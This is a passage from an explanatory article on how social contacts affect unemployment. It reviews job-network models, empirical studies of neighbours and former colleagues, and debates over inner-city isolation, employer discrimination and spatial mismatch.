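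In the last row, *a* falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the job seeker's chance drops by almost half even though no contact has lost a job. A hiring freeze would have this effect, for instance if firms used AI for work they would otherwise have given to new recruits. If openings halved and only 56% of contacts had jobs, the chance would be about 3%.

The calculation depends on several simplifying assumptions:

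- Contacts find or lose work independently of each other, and do not share the same jobless friends.
- Each contact knows exactly five people, counting the job seeker.
- Employed contacts always pass on what they hear, and every opening suits the job seeker.
- The job seeker's contacts are jobless as often as people in the neighbourhood, though real contacts may live elsewhere.

It also leaves out openings that the job seeker finds alone. The value of *a* is only an illustration, but for any small value, the chance at *e* = 0.56 is about a third of the chance at *e* = 0.90.

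### What follows over time

Calvó-Armengol and Jackson followed their model over many periods. In their main examples a period is a week, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.015, so people hear of an opening directly about once in ten weeks, and those with jobs lose them about once in 67 weeks. People with no contacts are unemployed 13.2% of the time. With one contact, this falls to 8.3%, and in a ring of four people, where everyone has two contacts, it falls to 6.3%. The second contact helps less than the first because news from that contact matters only when the person hears of no other opening.

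Unemployment also depends on how people are linked. Two groups of eight people can have the same number of links, but the group made up of tight local clusters will have more unemployment because its members hear about jobs from fewer sources. This fits Granovetter's argument about weak ties.

The model also links contacts' chances of being in work. Suppose Ben has a job and knows Ann and Carol, who are both jobless and do not know each other. In the short run, Ann and Carol compete, because job news that Ben gives to Carol cannot go to Ann. But if Carol finds work, she stops competing with Ann. She can also help Ben if he loses his job, and he can then help Ann. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson proved that, if the model's periods are short enough, this benefit outweighs the competition over the long run, so people who are linked even indirectly tend to be in or out of work at the same times. Jobless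 people would therefore cluster together even if everyone were equally able.

In another example, ten people with three contacts each form two groups of five joined by a single link. When nobody has a job, each person has a 10% chance of finding one in a given week. When five have jobs, each of the others has a 20.7% chance, and when nine do, the last jobless person has a 34.4% chance. Both high and low employment therefore help to sustain themselves.

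Someone who has been out of work for months probably has contacts who are out of work too, because employed contacts would probably have passed on a job by now. The chance of finding work therefore falls with time, even though the job seeker has not changed. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson cite a study by Lisa Lynch in which the chance of finding a job fell from 0.30 after one week of unemployment to 0.08 after eight weeks and 0.02 after a year.

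Contacts probably explain only a small part of that fall. Mayer (2011), in *Quantifying the effects of job matching through social networks*, simulated a similar process on more realistic networks, in which some people have many friends and a person's friends often know each other. News from contacts accounted for at most a fifth of the observed fall in people's chances of finding work. Differences between workers seemed to matter more, since those whom employers want leave unemployment first. In the simulation, contacts also reduced overall unemployment from 6.5% to 5%.

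### When people stop looking

Under these rules alone, two groups with the same pattern of contacts will eventually have the same job prospects, even if everyone in one group starts with a job and everyone in the other starts without one. Layoffs could therefore harm a group's prospects for a long time, but not permanently.

That changes if people can leave the labour market. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson let each person decide, once and for all, whether to stay. Staying has a cost, such as time spent on training, that varies at random between 80% and 100% of the wage. People stay if their expected income, weighted one-tenth on their present position and nine-tenths on their long-run chance of having a job, exceeds the cost. Each person who leaves makes staying less attractive to the others, so some leave only because others have. The table shows the percentage who leave when everyone in a group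 knows everyone else, and the percentage who leave only because others do.

| Size of group | Leave, if all start employed | Because others leave | Leave, if all start jobless | Because others leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 8.8 | 97.8 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 5.0 | 92.9 | 21.7 |
| 16 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 8.7 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 60.6 | 3.0 |

In a group of 16 that starts jobless, about 11 people stop looking for work, including one or two who would have kept looking if the others had. The employment gap between the two groups then becomes permanent. Many residents of Wilson's jobless neighbourhoods were likewise no longer looking for work.

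Contacts explain less of the difference than the table might suggest. Starting without a job reduces expected income by 0.1, and the costs of staying in the market span a range of only 0.2, so that reduction alone is enough to make half the group leave, whoever they know. In groups of 16, the two starting conditions differ by 58 points, of which only about 8 come from people following others out of the market. In groups of four, about 17 of the 67 points do.

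The range of costs matters just as much. In another of Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's examples, with four people and fewer openings, 69% give up when costs range from 0.8 to 1, including 27% who leave because others do. When costs range from 0.6 to 1, only 24% give up, including 3% who leave because others do. A chain reaction is likely only where many people are already close to giving up.

The model may also exaggerate the damage, because it assumes that people who have stopped looking for work still receive news of jobs and waste it. In practice, their friends would probably tell someone who was still looking. Each time a person gave up, the remaining job seekers would then have fewer rivals as well as fewer people to tell them about jobs.

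One link to a better-off group does little to help. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson returned to the two groups of five and gave everyone in one group a job at the start. In the jobless group, people without an outside contact had a 93% chance of giving up, compared with 91% for the person who had one. In the employed group, the person with the link had a 47% chance of giving up, compared with 42% for the others.

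### What the model implies for policy

If one person's job improves their friends' chances of finding work, a programme that gets someone into work also helps people who never took part. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson argue that it can therefore be better to help a group of people who know each other than to spread the same help widely. In their survey of research on job networks, Ioannides and Loury (2004) more firmly recommend that programmes target highly connected groups.

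The model supports this only in some conditions. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson imagined eight jobless people in a ring, each with three contacts, and removed the cost of staying in the labour market for two of them. When costs for the others ranged from 0.80 to 1, helping two people on opposite sides of the ring kept 57.9% of the group in the market, while helping two neighbours kept 52.9%. Spreading the help worked better because one active friend was often enough to persuade someone to stay. When costs ranged from 0.84 to 1, people often needed two active friends. The best choice was a pair with two friends in common, which kept 29.1% in the market, compared with 27.0% for the opposite pair. When costs were higher still, only the two people who received help stayed.

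Concentrated help is therefore most useful where people are discouraged but can still be persuaded, and even then its advantage in this example is small. The advantage depends on the people who receive help having friends in common, not just living on the same street, and an agency may find it hard to discover who shares friends.

Introducing people to each other also does little good if nobody has a vacancy to mention, as the halved openings in the monthly calculation suggest. Jackson (2021), in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots*, argues for "policy cocktails" that address economic and social causes together. Bolte and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure: job websites could show employers which applicants have not yet had a chance through a referral. Employers would then have no reason to assume that other firms had already rejected these applicants.

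### What the model leaves out

The 2004 model leaves out employers' choices. In the model, if news of a job reaches no jobless person, the job goes unfilled, so better contacts always mean more people in work. In a real labour market, the employer would probably advertise and hire someone else, so better contacts might change only who gets the job. Mayer suggests that his estimate of the effect on unemployment might be smaller if firms could create more vacancies in response.

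Employers in Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's model make no choices, so they cannot discriminate, and the two groups of workers differ only in how they start. They therefore show that a lasting gap between Black and white workers could arise without present-day prejudice. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson do not show that the actual gap arose this way, and they present their theory as an addition to theories of discrimination. Hearing about a vacancy does not help Black applicants if the employer will not hire them.

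The model also leaves out skills, since every job in it is the same and anyone can do it. Bentolila and colleagues point out that contacts usually help only in particular occupations. A laid-off machinist whose friends are all machinists may have many contacts and still hear of nothing useful once the machine shops close. More friends in the same trade would not help, even if some of them still had jobs.

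Finally, the pattern of contacts is assumed never to change, although work is one of the main places where people make new ones. Granovetter observed that someone who changes jobs creates a link between old colleagues and new ones. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's *Social Networks and Labour Market Transitions* models a job market in which two employed people are more likely to form a tie than an employed and a jobless person. Long unemployment then reduces both a person's number of useful contacts and the chance that existing contacts have jobs. The process can also work in reverse, because someone who finds a job without help gains colleagues who may later hear of another.

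## How much do neighbours and former colleagues help people find jobs?

How much employed contacts help is hard to measure, because comparing people who have many of them with people who have few would be misleading. People who know each other tend to be alike, so a capable worker probably has capable friends, most of whom will have jobs even if they never discuss vacancies. A shared event, such as the closure of a bus route, may also put several neighbours out of work in the same month, whether or not they know each other.

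Researchers therefore look for people who are alike in most ways but happen to have different contacts. In the studies of neighbours and former colleagues, they use census and employment records to find out who lived or worked near whom. They never observe anyone passing on news of a job, so they infer it from where people end up working.

### Neighbours on the same block

*Place of Work and Place of Residence* (Bayer, Ross and Topa, 2008) compared pairs of Boston residents who lived on the same city block with pairs who lived on different blocks of the same small neighbourhood. Families can usually choose a neighbourhood, but their block depends on which homes are vacant when they move. Same-block pairs should therefore be about as alike as pairs from nearby blocks, but more likely to know each other. The same-block pairs were about a third more likely to work on the same block as each other.

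This is good evidence that neighbours help each other get jobs at particular workplaces, but it does not show that they reduce unemployment, because the study measured where people worked rather than whether they had a job. The chance that any two residents of a large city work on the same block is very small, so an increase of a third accounts for few jobs.

Neighbours might also work in the same area because they take the same train. *Labor market networks and recovery from mass layoffs* (Hellerstein, Kutzbach and Neumark, 2019) describes an earlier study that accounted for this by comparing employers in the same census tract. People who worked for the same employer were more likely to be neighbours than people who worked for different employers in the same tract. Neighbours seemed to have an especially important influence on where less-educated workers, minorities and immigrants worked.

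### Laid-off workers and their neighbours' employers

The 2019 study covers 9.2 million Americans who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2005 and 2012. A layoff counted as a mass layoff if an employer with at least 25 workers shrank by 30% or more within a year. Hellerstein and her co-authors compared people who lost jobs at the same firm, in the same county and in the same quarter, but who lived in different census tracts. Any problems at the firm or in the local economy that the layoff reflected were therefore the same for everyone in each comparison.

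An employed neighbour can help only if that neighbour's employer is taking people on. The study's measure, the "active employer network", therefore combines neighbours' jobs with hiring where they work:

active employer network = (sum of the hiring rates at employed neighbours' workplaces) ÷ (number of adult neighbours, with or without jobs)

The hiring rate is the number of people a workplace hires in the quarter after the layoff, divided by the number of staff it had at the start of that quarter. Suppose a job seeker has ten neighbours, six of whom have jobs. Three work at a warehouse that hires 20 people for every 100 on its staff, and three work at a school that hires nobody. The measure is 3 × 0.20 ÷ 10, or 0.06. If the warehouse stops hiring, the measure falls to zero, even though six neighbours still have jobs.

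The table shows the share of people who were back in work in the quarter after their layoff, and how much that share rose with each local condition. Each effect compares a place at the 25th percentile for that condition with one at the 75th. Low earners are people who earned less than $50,000 a year before the layoff.

| | 2005–07 | 2008–10 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Back in work with any employer** | 63.8% | 53.2% | 60.4% |
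| Effect of a stronger neighbour network | +0.9 points | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| The same effect for low earners | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Effect of a higher local employment rate | +1.9 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Effect of a higher local hiring rate | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| **Back in work at a neighbour's employer** | 14.3% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Effect of a stronger neighbour network | +1.5 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

These estimates take account of workers' age, sex, race and past earnings, and of their neighbourhoods' poverty and schooling. The overall effect is small. In 2005–07, a stronger neighbour network put fewer than one extra person in a hundred back in work within the quarter. The effect on finding a job at a neighbour's employer is larger, raising the usual rate by roughly a tenth. This is better evidence that neighbours themselves helped, because a generally prosperous district would help people find work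 anywhere, and the model already accounts for hiring by other employers near the neighbours' workplaces.

The share who found work at a neighbour's employer may include people who got no help from a neighbour. A tract has thousands of residents, so a job seeker could easily join a firm that employs one of them without having met that person.

Some of those who joined a neighbour's employer would otherwise have found a job elsewhere. Across all years combined, every 100 extra hires at neighbours' employers were associated with about 65 more people in work, or about 72 among low earners. People who had earned more than $50,000 were also more likely to join a neighbour's employer if they had a stronger network, but they were no more likely to be in work, so neighbours seem to have affected only which job they got.

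Neighbours may matter more than the table suggests. Most residents of a tract do not know each other, so including them all dilutes the measured effect of those who do. Having more employed neighbours also means fewer rivals for vacancies, and the estimated effect of the local employment rate may include that benefit. But people choose where to live, and two colleagues from different neighbourhoods may differ in ways the records do not show. The study also excludes anyone who had held the job for less than a year, so it covers people with a recent work record, not the long-term jobless men Wilson described.

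It is less clear whether neighbours lead people to better jobs. *Do Job Market Networks Help Recovery from Mass Layoffs?* (Hellerstein, Kutzbach and Neumark, 2018) reported that workers who found jobs through network connections got jobs that paid more and lasted longer. The 2019 paper gives no results for earnings, partly because the authors' earlier findings on wages were less robust than those on how long people stayed in a job.

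### Former colleagues

A former colleague knows what a job seeker can do and may hear of suitable openings. Employment records also identify each worker's set of former colleagues, which differs even between two people who lose their jobs at the same firm on the same day.

The economists Federico Cingano and Alfonso Rosolia used this in a study of Treviso and Vicenza, two provinces in northern Italy. Their working paper, *People I Know* (2007), follows about 9,000 people who lost their jobs when some 1,000 manufacturing firms closed between 1980 and 1994. A job seeker's contacts were all the people who had worked at the same firm as them for at least a month in the previous five years, except those who lost their jobs in the same closure. Half the workers had 32 contacts or fewer, and on average 67% of a worker's contacts had jobs.

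Workers found jobs sooner when a larger share of their former colleagues were employed. An increase of about 20 percentage points in that share shortened unemployment by about 7%, or nearly three weeks. Cingano and Rosolia (2012) reported about 8% in the published version. A similarly large difference of one standard deviation in the worker's own previous wage shortened unemployment by about four weeks. So for people who have lost a job, former colleagues matter almost as much as some of their own characteristics.

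The Italian study also supports two predictions of the job-news models. People took longer to find work when their contacts knew more people who had just lost jobs in other closures, as expected if job seekers compete for the same news. An increase in employed contacts shortened the search by about five weeks more when it came from people who had recently changed jobs and so probably knew more about current openings.

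However, the sample includes only people who later found another job, which leaves out nearly a fifth of those who lost one. Many of these were young women or people over 50, and Cingano and Rosolia thought most of them had stopped looking for work. They found similar results when they allowed for this, but anyone who gave up because their contacts could not help would be missing from the main estimate.

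*Coworker networks in the labour market* (Glitz, 2017) reported a much larger effect in Germany. When the share of former colleagues in work was 10 percentage points higher, a displaced man's chance of having a job the next year was 7.5 points higher. An earlier version of the paper (Glitz, 2013), which explains the method, covers 10,916 men who lost their jobs when small firms closed in Hamburg, Cologne, Frankfurt and Munich in 1995 and 1996. Of these men, 72% were in work a year later.

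Glitz worried that even men from the same closing firm might resemble their own former colleagues in ways the records did not show. He therefore looked for men whose former colleagues had lost jobs through bad luck. If a colleague moves to another firm and that firm later makes mass layoffs, the colleague may lose a job for reasons that have nothing to do with the man left behind. Glitz used these layoffs as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in contacts' employment that should affect the job seeker in no other way. The calculation has two steps:

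1. When 10% more of a man's former colleagues had been through a later mass layoff, the share of his contacts in work was 1.3 points lower.
2. The man's own chance of having a job the next year was then about 1 point lower.

Dividing the fall in the man's own chance of being in work by the fall in his contacts' employment rate gives the estimate of about 0.75 percentage points for each point. Layoffs among his former colleagues after the year in question had no significant link with whether he was in work that year, which suggests that colleagues' layoffs were not just a sign that he was a weaker worker.

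The result is imprecise because the method depends on a small change in contacts' employment. The p-value is 0.052, and the true effect of a 10-point change could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and about 15 points. Without the instrument, the estimate for men from the same firm was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Glitz also found no effect on wages, and the effect on employment had disappeared by the second year. Whether the contacts' other former colleagues had jobs made no difference either, although the job-news models imply that those without jobs would compete with the job seeker.

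Glitz calculates that the comparable Italian estimate is 1.8 points after nine months, about a quarter of his own. The Italian estimate is safer to rely on because it is the only one of the two that is clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Could joblessness feed on itself at this rate?

The German and Italian estimates imply very different answers to how far joblessness spreads from neighbour to neighbour, as Wilson argues it does. Suppose layoffs reduce employment in a community by 10 percentage points, everyone's contacts live there, and the Italian estimate applies to all residents. The loss of employed contacts would reduce employment by another 1.8 points, that loss would reduce it by a further 0.3, and so on, for a total fall of about 12 points. With the German estimate, the further losses would be 7.5 points, then 5.6, and so on, for a total of about 40.

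| Effect on a person's own chance of work when 10 points fewer contacts have jobs | Total fall in employment after an initial loss of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1.8 points (Italy) | about 12 points |
| 7.5 points (Germany) | about 40 points |

This only illustrates what the two figures would imply. Both come from people who had just lost a job, which most residents at any given time have not, and most people have contacts outside their own community. The German effect also vanished within two years, too soon for job losses to lead to many further rounds of losses. The evidence from former colleagues therefore makes it plausible that losing contacts worsens job losses, but it gives little reason to expect total losses to be several times larger as a result.

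Neither study took place under the conditions Wilson described. In Treviso and Vicenza, unemployment was about 2% among people aged 25 to 50, so most job seekers had many employed contacts and many employers to approach. Employed contacts might matter more where almost everyone has lost theirs at once, or less where there are no vacancies to hear about.

### Which contacts help

Former colleagues strongly influence which firm hires someone. *Coworkers, Networks, and Job-Search Outcomes among Displaced Workers* (Saygin, Weber and Weynandt, 2021) found that Austrian firms were twice as likely to hire a displaced worker if a former colleague worked there. *Coworker Networks and the Labor Market Outcomes of Displaced Workers* (2023) found that firms in Portugal were three times as likely to hire such workers.

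These ratios are consistent with a modest effect on unemployment. Suppose a job seeker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a job at each of many firms, and knows someone at ten of them. If knowing someone doubles the chance at those ten firms, the overall chance of finding work rises by only about one percentage point.

The economists Gyetvai and Zhu found that displaced workers in low-skill jobs gained most from former colleagues who had worked in the same narrow occupation, while those in high-skill jobs gained most from former colleagues in other occupations.

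The evidence is less consistent on whether contacts help more when they work in the same industry as the job seeker. In Italy, contacts in the same industry were more useful, but in Germany, those who had moved to another industry were. In both countries, nearby contacts helped more.

All these studies observe people's contacts without changing them. LinkedIn, a professional networking website, changed its members' contacts at random by varying how its software suggested new connections. Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, analysed experiments that covered more than 20 million members over five years. Members made about 2 billion new connections in that time and started about 600,000 new jobs.

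The experiments partly support Granovetter's claim that acquaintances are a better source of jobs than close friends. When Rajkumar and colleagues measured a tie's strength by how many connections two people shared, moderately weak ties led to the most job moves, and people with almost no shared connections helped each other less. When they measured strength by how often two people interacted on the site, the weakest ties helped most.

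The pattern also varied by industry. Weak ties led to more job moves in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, while strong ties led to more moves in less digital industries. Advice to build up acquaintances may therefore help a software developer more than a warehouse worker.

LinkedIn assigned the suggestions at random, so similar people choosing each other as contacts cannot explain these results. But the members all used a professional networking site, and many already had jobs. The experiments compare one kind of tie with another, and do not show how much sooner either kind helps an unemployed person find work.

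Contacts can also help people decide whether to move away. A press release on idw, a German science news service, describes a study of East Germans who lost their jobs after reunification. Michelle Hansch, a researcher at RFBerlin and Humboldt University, said such workers can consider what their former colleagues are like and how good the jobs are before choosing where to go. Even so, surprisingly few moved from east to west.

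### When few employers are hiring

The Great Recession can show how much neighbours help people find work when hiring falls almost everywhere. About 64% of people who lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 were back in work the next quarter, compared with only 48% of those who lost them in 2009.

Hellerstein and colleagues tested whether neighbours had become less useful in finding work. A given score on their measure of neighbourhood networks helped about as much in 2008–10 as in 2005–07, with estimated effects of 0.246 and 0.268 respectively. But scores had fallen by more than a third by 2009, because fewer neighbours had jobs and their employers were hiring less.

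By a rough calculation from their figures, weaker neighbour networks would explain less than a tenth of the fall in the share of people back in work. The average network score fell from 0.108 to 0.077 between the two periods. Multiplying that fall by the estimated effect gives a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in the share back in work, compared with an actual drop of 10.6 points. The calculation applies differences between neighbourhoods to a change over time, which may not be exact, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

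Saygin, Weber and Weynandt found similar results in Austria, where displaced workers were more successful at finding jobs when a high share of their former colleagues worked at expanding firms. A few contacts at growing firms may therefore help a job seeker more than many contacts at shrinking ones.

These studies also compare job seekers with each other, so they count a job found through a contact as a gain even if another applicant would otherwise have got it. When there are few vacancies, that applicant is less likely to find other work.

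## Did inner-city residents lack contacts, or did employers and distrust shut them out?

The studies of neighbours and former colleagues did not cover the long-term jobless residents of poor Black districts. Wilson's third step requires that these residents knew few people with jobs and that this kept them out of work. Other researchers have argued that residents knew enough working people, but that those people would not recommend them or employers would not hire them.

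### How many residents knew people with jobs?

The most detailed count comes from Wilson's 1987 Chicago survey. Interviewers asked parents in the city's poorer census tracts whether each of the three people they felt closest to, outside their family and household, had a job. Small (2007), in *Racial Differences in Networks*, analysed the answers of about 2,200 parents. Among Black parents, 28% had no close friend with a job, compared with 19% of white parents, 26% of Mexican parents and 36% of Puerto Rican parents. The gap between Black and white parents was no longer statistically significant once Small controlled for personal circumstances such as age, income and schooling.

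Neighbourhood poverty made a clearer difference. Small estimated the chance of having no employed close friend for a Black man who had not finished high school, did not own his home, lived with no other adult and was otherwise average. The chance was 23% if 13% of people in his neighbourhood were poor, 35% if 48% were poor, and 42% if 66% were poor. The share of residents who were Black had no measurable effect of its own.

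People in poor neighbourhoods therefore had fewer working friends than similar people elsewhere, as Wilson said, but most still had at least one. As neighbourhood poverty rises from 13% to 66%, Small's estimate of the number of close friends this man has falls from 1.86 to 1.58, and the number who are employed falls from 1.45 to 1.09. The employed share of his close friends falls only from about 78% to 69%.

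In the simplified monthly calculation of how job news spreads, that change would reduce the chance of hearing about a job through five contacts from about 12% to 9%. If a job seeker's contacts were jobless as often as men in low-income Black neighbourhoods, the chance would fall much further, from 17% to 6%.

These figures cover only close friends, and Granovetter thought acquaintances were more useful for finding work. They also do not prove that living in a poor neighbourhood makes people lose employed friends. Small accounted for household income but not for whether the parents themselves had jobs, and someone who loses a job may lose touch with colleagues and then move somewhere cheaper.

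Other surveys produced similar results. In *Neighborhood Poverty and the Social Isolation of Inner-City African American Families*, Rankin and Quane (2000) tried to separate the isolation that comes from being poor from that of living in a poor neighbourhood. According to Small's summary, they found that people in poorer neighbourhoods had fewer ties to employed people and college graduates, and more ties to people on public assistance. Roberto Fernandez and David Harris, using the Chicago survey in a chapter of Harrell and Peterson's *Drugs, Crime, and Social Isolation* (1992), found that neighbourhood poverty was associated with smaller and less mainstream networks, especially among Black women.

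In Atlanta, Leann Tigges, Irene Browne and Gary Green (1998) also found smaller networks in poor neighbourhoods. Two-thirds of the poor Black people in their study had no college graduate among their friends and relatives.

Both personal and neighbourhood poverty seem to matter. Personal circumstances explain much of the gap between Black and white parents in Chicago, but neighbourhood poverty still predicts isolation among people in similar circumstances.

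A neighbourhood is also a poor guide to whom a resident knows. Desmond and An (2015), in *Neighborhood and Network Disadvantage among Urban Renters*, surveyed 1,086 households in Milwaukee between 2009 and 2011. They scored neighbourhoods on conditions such as poverty and crime, and residents' networks on matters such as their close friends' and relatives' jobs, schooling and time in prison. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.26, so each explains about 7% of the variation in the other. Of the 496 people in worse-than-average neighbourhoods, 180 had better-than-average networks. When asked how many close friends or close relatives lived in their neighbourhood, respondents most often answered none.

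Milwaukee's renters in 2010 may have found it easier to keep in touch across a city than Chicago's poor did in 1987. Even so, the results show the risk of inferring people's contacts from their address, as Wilson had to do in *The Truly Disadvantaged*.

### Contacts who passed on news but did not vouch

Wilson meant that inner-city residents had contact with people who could not help them find work, not that they were friendless. Klinenberg (2002) pointed this out in *Alone in the City* and said that other researchers had misread Wilson. Elliott (1999) had argued that poor neighbourhoods affect the quality of people's job contacts as well as the number.

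In *Ghettos and Barrios*, Elliott and Sims (2001) used a 1992–1994 survey of Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles to examine what contacts did for job seekers. They defined a ghetto as a neighbourhood where at least 75% of residents were Black and at least 35% were poor. A barrio was the Latino equivalent. The table shows how recent job seekers looked for work and how they found their latest job. The last row combines the paper's figures on how many people found jobs through contacts with its figures on how those contacts helped.

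| | Black, mainly white area | Black, mainly Black area | Black, ghetto | Latino, barrio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate of the area | under 35% | under 35% | 35% or more | 35% or more |
| Looked for work through contacts | 70% | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Found their job through a contact | 39% | 52% | 46% | 75% |
| Found it through a contact who spoke to the employer | 10% | 11% | 8% | 35% |

People in ghettos asked their contacts for help nearly as often as people in barrios did, but got less of it. When a contact did help someone in a ghetto find a job, it was usually just by telling them about the vacancy. Only 18% of these contacts had spoken to the employer, compared with 47% in barrios. About 22% of Black workers in ghettos had found their job through someone who already worked at the firm, compared with 56% of Latino workers in barrios.

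Neither a simple shortage of contacts nor the type of neighbourhood explains this pattern well. Wilson's account implies that Black workers in ghettos should receive fewer recommendations than those elsewhere, but the differences between the three kinds of area were small and not statistically significant. The sample could easily have missed a real difference, because only 50 of the ghetto residents had found work through a contact. The hiring figures also leave out people who found no job, who may have been the most isolated.

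Part of the gap between Black and Latino workers reflects immigration, since immigrants often rely on relatives and friends to find work. After Elliott and Sims accounted for birthplace, English, schooling and other differences, workers in barrios were not significantly more likely than those in ghettos to have found their jobs through contacts.

### Employers who preferred other applicants

A recommendation helps little if the employer will not act on it. Joleen Kirschenman and Kathryn Neckerman (1991) reported on interviews with Chicago employers that formed part of Wilson's project. Drawing on this and similar studies, Elliott and Sims concluded that employers tended to rank Black applicants last and were especially wary of those from poor inner-city neighbourhoods.

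Employers also chose where to look for applicants. More than 40% of the firms Wilson's team interviewed advertised entry-level jobs in neighbourhood and ethnic papers rather than Chicago's main daily newspapers, according to the review in Issues in Science and Technology. Some firms recruited from Catholic schools but not from the city's public high schools, and some avoided state employment agencies. These choices excluded many Black job seekers before they could apply. They also made contacts more valuable, because people these channels did not reach could learn of a vacancy only from someone who knew about it.

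Employers may not hire in the way they describe in interviews. Some may also have had reason to worry about applicants' skills. Elliott and Sims considered it relatively unimportant whether employers' preferences came from prejudice or from real differences in skill, but the distinction matters for policy. Training can help people who lack skills, but it does much less for applicants whom employers reject because of their race.

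Philip Kasinitz and Jan Rosenberg (1996) surveyed employers in Red Hook, a poor neighbourhood on the Brooklyn waterfront, and found that few residents held the private-sector jobs nearby. Red Hook WaterStories' *Social Isolation and Employment on the Brooklyn Waterfront* quotes their conclusion that firms filled most jobs "via social networks that exclude local residents". Many firms also considered residents undesirable, partly because of their race and partly because of where they lived. Public employers often preferred local people, but formal educational requirements limited how many they could hire.

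The Red Hook survey supports Wilson's reply to Ellwood that nearby jobs are little use to people outside the networks through which firms hire, but it is equally good evidence of discrimination. Employers there recruited through closed networks and also distrusted residents, so the survey cannot show how many residents would have got jobs if they had known the right people.

Deirdre Royster separated the two explanations more clearly in *Race and the Invisible Hand* (2003). She interviewed 25 Black and 25 white men who had graduated from the same vocational school in Baltimore. The white graduates generally found better jobs, often because white teachers, relatives or friends introduced them to employers. Black graduates received encouragement from their teachers but few such introductions. Both groups knew the same teachers, so a lack of contact cannot explain why the teachers helped white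 graduates more. The study covered only one school, so it cannot show how common such unequal help was.

### Why people with jobs kept quiet

Black workers could also be reluctant to recommend other Black job seekers. Smith (2005), in *Don't put my name on it*, interviewed 105 low-income Black people in a midwestern city. More than 80% worried about helping job seekers they knew. They feared that these people lacked motivation, would take up too much of their time, or would behave irresponsibly at work and damage the interviewees' own reputations.

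Smith found that workers' decisions to recommend a job seeker depended on the job seeker's reputation and their own standing with the employer. Workers whom the employer valued were usually willing to help even people with poor records, because one bad recommendation would not ruin their standing. Those with weaker reputations had more to lose and were much more selective. Willingness to help also varied with how close workers were to the job seeker and how well off their own neighbourhoods were.

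Contacts risk their reputation more by referring someone than by passing on news of a vacancy. This could explain why contacts in Elliott and Sims's survey so often mentioned a vacancy without speaking to the employer. Because of this risk, people in insecure, low-paid work, who are the most likely to know a jobless neighbour, may be the least able to recommend one.

Katherine Newman found the same fear of unreliable referrals among the low-wage workers she studied for *No Shame in My Game* (1999). She also found that people looked down on fast-food work. One teenager would not tell his friends where he worked in case they mocked him, so he could not have told them about openings there.

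Smith's interviews show what people worried about, but not how many jobs others missed because of their reluctance. Such reluctance also occurs outside poor Black neighbourhoods. Marin (2012) interviewed entry-level white-collar workers and found that, even when they knew of a job and a suitable candidate, they shared the news less than a third of the time. A refusal probably does more harm to someone with only one or two useful contacts than to someone who can ask several others.

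Close ties can hurt a job seeker's chances. *Why Tie Strength Matters*, a study of jobholders at a large public employer, found that they often withheld help from friends and relatives whose poor work records or personal failings they knew about. Besides hearing of different jobs, acquaintances may therefore be useful because they know less about the job seeker.

Job seekers can also lose trust in their contacts. In *Lone Pursuit* (2007), Smith described people who preferred to look for work alone because they expected others to blame them for being jobless. They were probably a minority of active job seekers, since 80% of the job seekers in the ghettos Elliott and Sims studied had used contacts.

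### Were the jobs too far away?

In 1968, the economist John Kain attributed Black joblessness to spatial mismatch, which he blamed on housing segregation and poor transport. Long journeys are costly and make it harder to attend interviews or arrive on time. People also hear less about vacancies in places they seldom visit. This resembles a lack of contacts, so evidence that distance matters does not necessarily count against Wilson's third step.

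In several later tests, distance from jobs alone explained little. Quillian found that the central city's share of jobs had no significant effect on joblessness in low-income Black neighbourhoods. Pastor and Adams, in *Keeping Down with the Joneses*, studied male workers in Los Angeles County and found that living in a poor neighbourhood seemed to reduce wages more than living far from jobs did. They suggested that poor areas have worse job networks, but they inferred this from wages. Because they sampled only men who had jobs, their study also cannot show why other men had none.

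Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Melissa McInerney tested the hypothesis more directly in 2008 by asking who got the jobs near Black workers' homes. Low-skilled Black workers did not lack jobs nearby, but they got those jobs only when employers were hiring other Black workers. White workers likewise had better prospects when more white people worked in the area where they lived, but not when more Black people did. Discrimination could explain the result for Black workers, but the similar pattern among white workers led the economists to favour racially divided networks as the explanation. They later used records matching workers to their workplaces and again found that networks of neighbours seemed to be divided by race.

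Distance from jobs may still matter for some people. Fredrik Andersson and colleagues reported in 2014 that low-paid workers who had lost their jobs found work sooner if they could reach suitable jobs more easily from home. The Bridges to Work experiment tested whether transport was enough to get many inner-city residents into suburban jobs, as it should be if distance were the main obstacle.

### Different obstacles need different remedies

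Each explanation implies a different remedy, and a remedy for one obstacle may do little about another.

| Main obstacle | What should help | What would probably do little |
|---|---|---|
| Residents know too few people with jobs | Introductions to working people | Transport to firms that hire through closed networks |
| Contacts will not vouch for them | An agency that recommends them instead, or a paid trial that lets them prove themselves | Meeting more people who are just as worried about their own jobs |
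| Employers reject them because of race or address | Enforcing discrimination law, and advertising jobs openly with the same test for everyone | Contacts whose opinion the employer ignores |
| Suitable jobs are too far away | Transport, or housing nearer the jobs | More contacts in the same neighbourhood |

Local organisations can sometimes take the place of personal contacts. SSRC's *A different perspective on social isolation* describes evidence that they can connect poor people to resources. A childcare centre, for example, can do this even if parents do not form lasting relationships with staff or each other.

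These obstacles can reinforce one another. Elliott and Sims suggested that an employer who hires one Black worker from the inner city may still avoid recruiting that worker's friends. If the worker senses this and has an insecure job, recommending a neighbour looks risky. The employer then meets few applicants who might change his or her mind, and the neighbour seems to have no useful contacts. Discrimination can therefore weaken job networks, and researchers who study only the networks may mistake its effects for isolation.

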